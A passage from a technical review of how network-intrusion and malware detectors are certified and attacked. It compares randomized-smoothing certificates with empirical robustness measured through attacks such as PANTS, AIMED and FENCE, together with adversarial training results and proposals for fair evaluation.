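One-hot encoding adds features without adding information. By Li's count, it expands NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset, from 48 features to 122, and UNSW-NB15 from 42 to 193. Applying the conversion to the encoded columns raises the radius for a change of 0.05 from 0.35 to 0.55 on NSL-KDD and from 0.32 to 0.69 on UNSW-NB15. Li left both datasets out because the attacker's budget applied to the original features and had no clear meaning after encoding.

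The larger radii don't describe a real attack either, since no sender can change a protocol column by 0.05. If an attacker changes n numeric features by ε each and switches c categories, the length of the change is √(nε² + 2c). For 40 numeric features, ε = 0.05 and one switch, this is 1.45, and the switch alone would give 1.41. The length doesn't depend on how many categories are available.

The more values a categorical field can take, the more often noise hides the true one. RT-IoT2022 has three protocols and 66 services. If both fields were one-hot encoded and smoothed with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, a wrong category would have the largest value in about 13% of the noisy copies for protocol and about 62% for service. Discrete noise avoids this, and Delattre and colleagues count an altered field once, however many columns encode it.

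### Computing cost per input

The times below come from different machines and models, so only large differences are meaningful. Some are converted from totals for many inputs, and the random-deletion time is extrapolated from 100 copies.

| Method and model | Work per input | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, ImageNet network | 100,000 model runs | 110 s |
| Gaussian smoothing, language model with 8 billion parameters | 220 model runs | About 7 to 20 s |
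| Linear BARS, Kitsune | 10,000 model runs | 0.014 s |
| Random deletion, MalConv | 4,000 model runs | About 68 s |
| Chunk voting, MalConv | One run per chunk | 0.01 s |
| α-CROWN, Kitsune, one radius | Search through the network | 0.14 s |
| Integer program, boosted trees | Search over combinations of leaves | 47 s to 68 min |
| Merging leaves, boosted trees | Partial search | 0.3 to 13 s |
| Monotone model | One model run | No extra time |

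For smoothing, the total computation is the number of votes multiplied by the computation for one model run. Adding features barely changes this total if the radius stays the same. The language-model figure is based on Li's time of one to two hours per model and dataset for three noise levels. Li rules out real-time use. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for BARS, one machine could certify about 72 flows a second.

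An exact solver's worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but the number of features is a poor guide to its actual time. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues on ordinarily trained trees, the integer program took about six minutes per example for handwritten digits, which have 784 features, and 68 minutes for particle-physics data, which has 28. One likely reason is that many trees must test the same few features, so changing one feature affects more trees at once.

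Verified rules and monotone models move the cost to the time before deployment.

### Replacing the votes with a prediction

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the standard method takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a surrogate network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered photograph. They measure how far its predictions exceed the counted shares on separate data, then subtract a safety margin from each prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.97 and the margin is 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.92), or about 0.35.

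This replaces up to 10,000 model runs with one. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and the computation saved exceeded the computation used for preparation after about 100,000 inputs. However, the guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the data used to set the margin, which is not true of inputs an attacker designs to mislead the surrogate.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly accounts for altered inputs. It replaces the full certificate with a quicker test and sets the test's threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs have their label flipped by an attacker and still pass. Only the unaltered inputs must resemble the calibration data. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the number of model runs per photograph fell from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 choose the label. The share of certified photographs fell from 70.1% to 56.1%.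 Running the full certificate on photographs that failed the quicker test raised the share to 72.4% but took 829 runs on average.

An average guarantee is risky when attacks are rare. If 2% of flows are attacks, the test could wrongly approve every one of them and still stay within the 5% limit. Calibrating on attack flows alone would prevent this for familiar kinds of attack, but not for new ones.

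### Reducing what the certificate has to cover

A defender can also reduce the required radius by using fewer features. Covering a change of 0.05 in each of the 40 hand-picked malware features described earlier requires a radius of 0.32, compared with 2.44 for all of EMBER's features. However, the boosted trees were less accurate with those 40 features.

Adding noise only to the columns an attacker controls keeps the other columns available to the classifier. For RT-IoT2022, this cuts the required radius from 0.46 to 0.26. But the certificate doesn't cover the other columns, and some of them change when the sender pads a packet.

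Another approach discards noisy copies that break the rules for valid records, so that the classifier never has to handle them. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that this can invalidate the usual radius. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of the copies and 90% of those vote "malicious". The usual formula would give a radius of 1.28σ, but this may not hold because the share of copies kept can change when the input moves. A valid radius can be calculated from shares of all copies, including the discarded ones. Here 9% were kept and labelled "malicious" and 1% were kept and labelled otherwise, which gives 0.49σ.

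The usual formula remains valid if the set of permitted vectors is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Column ranges and rules such as "smallest packet ≤ mean ≤ largest packet" meet this condition, but a choice between separate categories does not. Discarding also wastes more copies as features are added. If 14 columns are at their lower limit of zero, independent noise keeps all of them non-negative in only one copy out of 16,384. Repairing each copy after adding the noise, for instance by clipping it, wastes no copies, and the certificate remains valid as long as the repair rule is fixed.

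Feature grouping and partition voting avoid the factor √d by counting altered groups, however large the change within each group. They lose some of the evidence that comes from combining groups, and a single edit can alter more groups than the guarantee covers.

Listing the actions an attacker can take can reduce the count further. The PDF verifier needs 42 boxes to cover an insertion into any one subtree, although the vector has 3,514 features. Covering insertions into any two subtrees would take 861 boxes, and any three 11,480, so the number of boxes now depends on how many actions the attacker combines. The guarantee does not cover any action missing from the list.

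For network traffic, a defender who adds noise to packets can state the certificate as limits on padding, delay and dummy packets, instead of limits on dozens of linked feature columns. The defender needs the packet sequence, which an exported flow record no longer contains, and must recompute the features for every noisy copy. A version of the dimension problem also returns for long flows. The simple packet-level construction described earlier certified 391 bytes of padding in total, which averages 39 bytes per packet in a flow of ten packets but less than half a byte per packet in a flow of a thousand.

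## The gap between certified and measured robustness

Suppose a tester tries to certify a detector's answer for each of 1,000 malicious flows against a set of changes, then attacks every flow with changes from that set. The table sorts hypothetical results into four groups.

| Outcome | Flows |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the unaltered flow | 120 |
| An attack changes the detector's correct answer | 80 |
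| The answer is correct and certified | 600 |
| The answer is correct, but neither the proof nor the attacks succeed | 200 |

Certified accuracy is 60% and empirical robustness is 80%. The 200 undecided flows in the last row account for the gap. The detector may be robust on some of these flows and vulnerable on others.

### Why a flow stays undecided

There are five possible causes:

- A smoothed classifier takes too few votes, so the lower confidence bound falls short although the true vote share would be enough.
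- The smoothing proof assumes the worst base classifier with the observed vote share, and the real one is usually more stable.
- A relaxed verifier overestimates the range of possible outputs, as plain interval bounds often do.
- The certified set includes records that no traffic can produce, and the detector gives a wrong answer only on those.
- The attacks miss a feasible change that does fool the detector.

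Where an exact search is possible, a tester can separate these causes in four steps:

1. Certify the undecided flows again with many more votes. Any flow that now gets a certificate had too few votes before.
2. Search the whole certified set for a change that alters the answer. If none exists, the proof or the bounds were too pessimistic.
3. If such a change exists, repeat the search with the feasibility rules added. If only impossible records alter the answer, the certified set was too large.
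4. If a feasible change remains, the attacks were too weak.

If the four steps account for 20, 70, 60 and 50 of the undecided flows, the detector withstands every feasible change in the set on 750 of the 1,000 flows. Its robustness is then 75%, which is 15 points above its certified accuracy and 5 points below its empirical robustness.

Exact search works for tree ensembles and for small numbers of discrete changes. Lee and colleagues tried every change of two pixels and found 15 points more robustness than their certificate guaranteed. Because the search was exhaustive, none of that difference comes from weak attacks. In Zaro's tests on decision trees, the solver left at most 0.5% of the attack flows undecided. A smoothed language model is far too large for such a search, so a tester can only add votes and try stronger attacks. The tester can check an attack's strength by running it on a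 small model whose feasible evasions an exact verifier has already found, and counting how many of them the attack finds.

Comparing certified and measured robustness can expose a faulty proof. If an attack stays inside the certified set and changes the predicted label, the certificate is wrong. Smoothing allows for a few such errors, about 10 in 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001. But if the attack goes beyond the certified set, empirical robustness can fall below certified accuracy without contradicting the proof.

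### Li's attack on smoothed detectors

Li compared the certified accuracy of the smoothed language models described earlier with their robustness to attacks. The attacks changed each of the sender's columns by up to 0.05 or 0.15. Li generated the altered flows by attacking XGBoost, then tested the language models on them. The language models voted over 20 noisy copies of each flow. Empirical robustness ranged from 91.4% to 100%, and certified accuracy from 59.4% to 81.7%.

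Li's empirical figure is a share of the flows that the model labelled correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all flows. The smoothed Qwen3-8B labelled 79% of the CIC-IDS-2018 flows correctly, so its empirical figure of 91.4% corresponds to about 72% of all flows.

The attack and the certificate also cover different sets of changes. Li compared an attack of up to 0.05 per column with a certificate at an L2 radius of 0.05. But changing all 14 columns by 0.05 gives an L2 length of 0.187, so most of the changes the attack allows lie outside the certificate. The next table corrects for both differences. Its fourth column is a rough estimate because it uses the models' accuracy from a separate test. The certified figures match Li's results for Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 and LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021.

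| Dataset | Largest change per column | Empirical, as reported | Empirical, share of all flows | Certified, as reported | Certified, matching radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 91.4% | 72% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 91.4% | 72% | 59.4% | 0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 98.4% | 87% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 100% | 88% | 70.0% | 0% |

For CIC-IDS-2018 at 0.05, the gap between certified and measured robustness shrinks from 24 points to 5 when both use the same denominator, then widens to 17 when both also use the same set of changes. For HIKARI-2021, the gap shrinks from 17 points to 5, then widens to 22.

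The zeros occur because there are too few votes. A change of 0.15 per column corresponds to radii of 0.56 and 0.75, but 200 unanimous votes at σ = 0.25 certify a radius of at most 0.456. Certifying 0.56 would take at least 555 unanimous votes, and 0.75 about 5,100.

At small radii, more votes help much less. In Li's test, using 1,000 votes raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by at most 4.1 points, although Li suggests that the gap reflects how cautious the confidence bound is with 200 votes and that more votes would narrow it.

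The attacks were also weak. Without smoothing, the language models misclassified only about 4% to 19% of the altered flows, so there were few errors for smoothing to prevent. An attack designed against decision trees exploits their thresholds, which a language model may not have. A direct attack on the smoothed model might find many more failures.

### Training on records that cannot exist

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model during training and adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. The choice of attack therefore affects both the model and the measurement of its robustness. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training with fast attacks that ignore feasibility can prepare a model for realistic ones. Altering a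 malware feature vector with PGD, a standard gradient attack, took 0.002 seconds, while AIMED, which edits the program itself and checks in a sandbox that it still runs, took 45 seconds.

For botnet traffic, they used three subsets of CTU-13. The realistic attack was FENCE, which changes one flow feature and then updates the features linked to it. All FENCE records satisfied the traffic constraints, while no PGD records did. For malware, they attacked a random forest. The table gives the share of realistically altered inputs that each model still labelled correctly.

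| Test | No adversarial training | Trained on PGD records | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, Neris subset | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot subset | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut subset | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

PGD training fully protected the botnet detectors but barely protected the malware detector. Neither adding feasibility rules to the feature-space attack nor raising the number of altered records from 1,500 to 6,000 made the malware detector more robust.

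Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved each input, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles). For botnet traffic, the similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97. On the Neris subset, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. For malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED moved the inputs much further. AIMED often changed the features for imported functions, while the feature-space attack with feasibility rules changed only byte frequencies.

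The perfect scores apply only to FENCE at one budget. The study did not test the hardened botnet detectors against the evolutionary search that had earlier evaded a neural network on every CTU-13 botnet record. The Rbot detector also had a poor AUC to begin with, at 63.5%. The malware model's 95.2% was also measured against the attack that supplied its training data.

### The same detectors under a stronger attack

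*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluated more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including CTU-13 and the malware data from the previous study. The attack starts with a fast gradient method that respects the constraints, then runs an evolutionary search, with the total change limited to an L2 length of 0.5. The table shows the share of botnet flows that each of five kinds of network detected.

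| Network | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| TabNet | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

After ordinary training, all five models had almost the same accuracy on unaltered flows, but their detection rates under attack ranged from 0% to 95.3%. Adversarial training greatly improved VIME's detection under attack, but it caused TabNet to miss nearly all botnet flows even without an attack. TabNet's detection rate no longer fell under attack only because it was already close to zero.

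On the malware data, every network kept a robust accuracy between 92% and 99%. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust, but that is too broad, because robustness within an L2 budget of 0.5 is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can rewrite parts of a file. On the same dataset, AIMED, which makes much larger changes than feature-space attacks did in that study, had reduced a random forest to 76.3%. The models differ, so the figures don't show that AIMED would defeat the neural networks.

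How a benchmark counts invalid records also affects measured robustness. When an attack produces a record that breaks the constraints, *TabularBench* restores the original and counts it as correctly classified. An attack that ignores the constraints therefore often fails, and the model looks robust. The same model looks fragile in studies that count invalid records as successful attacks. This difference explains why some researchers warn that ignoring constraints overstates robustness, while others warn that it understates it.

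To check whether the attack had enough computing time, Simonetto and colleagues raised the gradient steps from 10 to 100 and the search steps from 100 to 1,000. On phishing data, their best defences remained robust. Raising the L2 budget to 5 had a larger effect, reducing the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained TabNet to 0%, while that of a version also trained on synthetic records stayed above 40%.

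In 2025, Djilani and colleagues applied the same attack to two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. These networks are pre-trained on synthetic tables and can classify a new dataset without further training. On loan data, TabPFNv2 had a robust accuracy of 8.5% and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. The foundation models accept at most 500 features, so they could not be tested on the botnet and malware data.

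### Attacks that a solver keeps realisable

Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, work with packet sequences. Their system, PANTS, combines a feature-space attack with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. It works in four steps:

1. The attack proposes a feature vector that the classifier would get wrong.
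2. PANTS ranks the features by how much the attack changed them.
3. It passes them to the solver one at a time, together with the attacker's limits and the rules of the network. If no packet sequence fits, it drops the latest feature and tries the next.
4. It computes the features of each sequence the solver finds and checks whether the classifier gets them wrong.

If the attack sets the mean packet size to 240 bytes and the largest packet to 150, for example, no traffic can match both values. PANTS keeps the feature with the larger change and drops the other, and the remaining change may still be enough to fool the classifier.

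In the main tests, an attacker at one end of the connection could delay the flow by up to 20% of its duration, add up to 20 dummy packets and pad up to 20% of the packets. An attacker along the route could only add delay. The classifiers detected VPN traffic, identified apps or estimated video quality, so none was an intrusion detector.

In the median test, PANTS succeeded on 35.3% of flows and Amoeba, one of the attacks used to test CertTA, succeeded on 19.6%. Testing with Amoeba alone would have put median robustness at about 80%, rather than the 65% measured with PANTS.

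Jin and Apostolaki also measured how well attacks transfer between models. Flows altered to fool a random forest fooled a convolutional network 36.5% of the time and a transformer 41.8% of the time, while direct attacks on those two models succeeded 94.3% and 99.8% of the time. This suggests that Li's transferred attacks, which also came from a tree model, could have missed many failures. But the same flows fooled a simple neural network 95.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% for direct attacks, so PANTS had missed some feasible evasions too.

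Retraining the classifiers on PANTS's altered flows improved their robustness by 52.7%, averaged over three attacks (PANTS, Amoeba and BAP), compared with 21.8% for retraining on Amoeba's flows. These figures are almost certainly relative reductions in attack success. The reported improvement against BAP is 50.5%, but BAP had succeeded on only 10.3% of flows in the median test, so its success rate could hardly have fallen by 50 percentage points. If the figures are relative, a fall in attack success from 40% to about 19% would count as a 52.7% improvement.

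Accuracy on ordinary traffic changed little; the lowest figure for app identification fell from 76.7% to 74.0%. The retrained models also resisted attackers with larger budgets than those in the training data. Jin and Apostolaki found that retraining the app classifiers on PGD's unrealistic records instead did not improve robustness. Dyrmishi and colleagues found much the same in their malware experiment.

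Jin and Apostolaki argue that certificates cannot match the empirical robustness of adversarial training, and that empirical robustness is the better guide to real risk. The second claim depends on measuring robustness with attacks that are close to the best possible. Results from an earlier attack, Amoeba, had made the same classifiers look considerably safer than they were, and Jin and Apostolaki acknowledge that they have no proof that their own attack, PANTS, finds every evasion.

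A tester could combine the two approaches by giving PANTS a packet-level certificate's limits on padding, delay and dummy packets, so that the attack searches exactly the set that the proof covers. The attack would also have to target the smoothed classifier's vote, because a flow that fools the base classifier once may still be classified correctly by the vote.

### Stable answers that are wrong

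*Breaking certified defenses* obtained certificates for wrong labels by making large changes to photographs. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, by Vo, Haq and colleagues, did the same with smaller changes.

A model can also certify wrong labels when there is no attack. Li trained a language model on HIKARI-2021 and tested it on CIC-IDS-2018, using the three classes that both datasets share. The smoothed model never abstained, so every flow got a certified radius above zero, but only 33.3% of the labels were correct, the same accuracy a model would get by giving every flow the same label if the three classes were equally large.

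Certified accuracy would reveal this failure, but it cannot be computed in operation because nobody knows the correct labels. The share of inputs with a certificate would have been 100%, so a defender who monitors only that share could mistake a detector that no longer works on new traffic for a very robust one.

### Comparing a proof with an attack

A fair comparison keeps four things the same for both tests:

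- The set of changes. If the certificate allows 200 bytes of padding, the main attack should use at most 200 bytes, with larger attacks reported separately. The report should also give the feature scaling and the treatment of invalid records.
- The model. The attacker should target the smoothed classifier with the same noise level and number of votes, and should know that it adds noise. Transferred attacks can supplement a direct attack but not replace it.
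- The inputs. Both tests should use the same flows or files, with separate results for malicious and harmless ones, since a certificate for a "benign" verdict answers a different question from one for a "malicious" verdict.
- The denominator. Both percentages should cover all inputs, including those the model gets wrong before any attack, and should treat abstentions the same way. Jin and Apostolaki say that they divide successful attacks by all original flows, yet they report 99.8% success against a transformer that was at most 82% accurate. That is possible only if they left out the flows it already misclassified or counted them as successes.

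Readers can calculate either percentage from the raw counts for the four groups in the opening table. In the invented example, empirical robustness is 80% of all flows but 91% of those the detector labelled correctly before the attack, so changing the denominator for empirical robustness alone would widen the gap from 20 points to 31.
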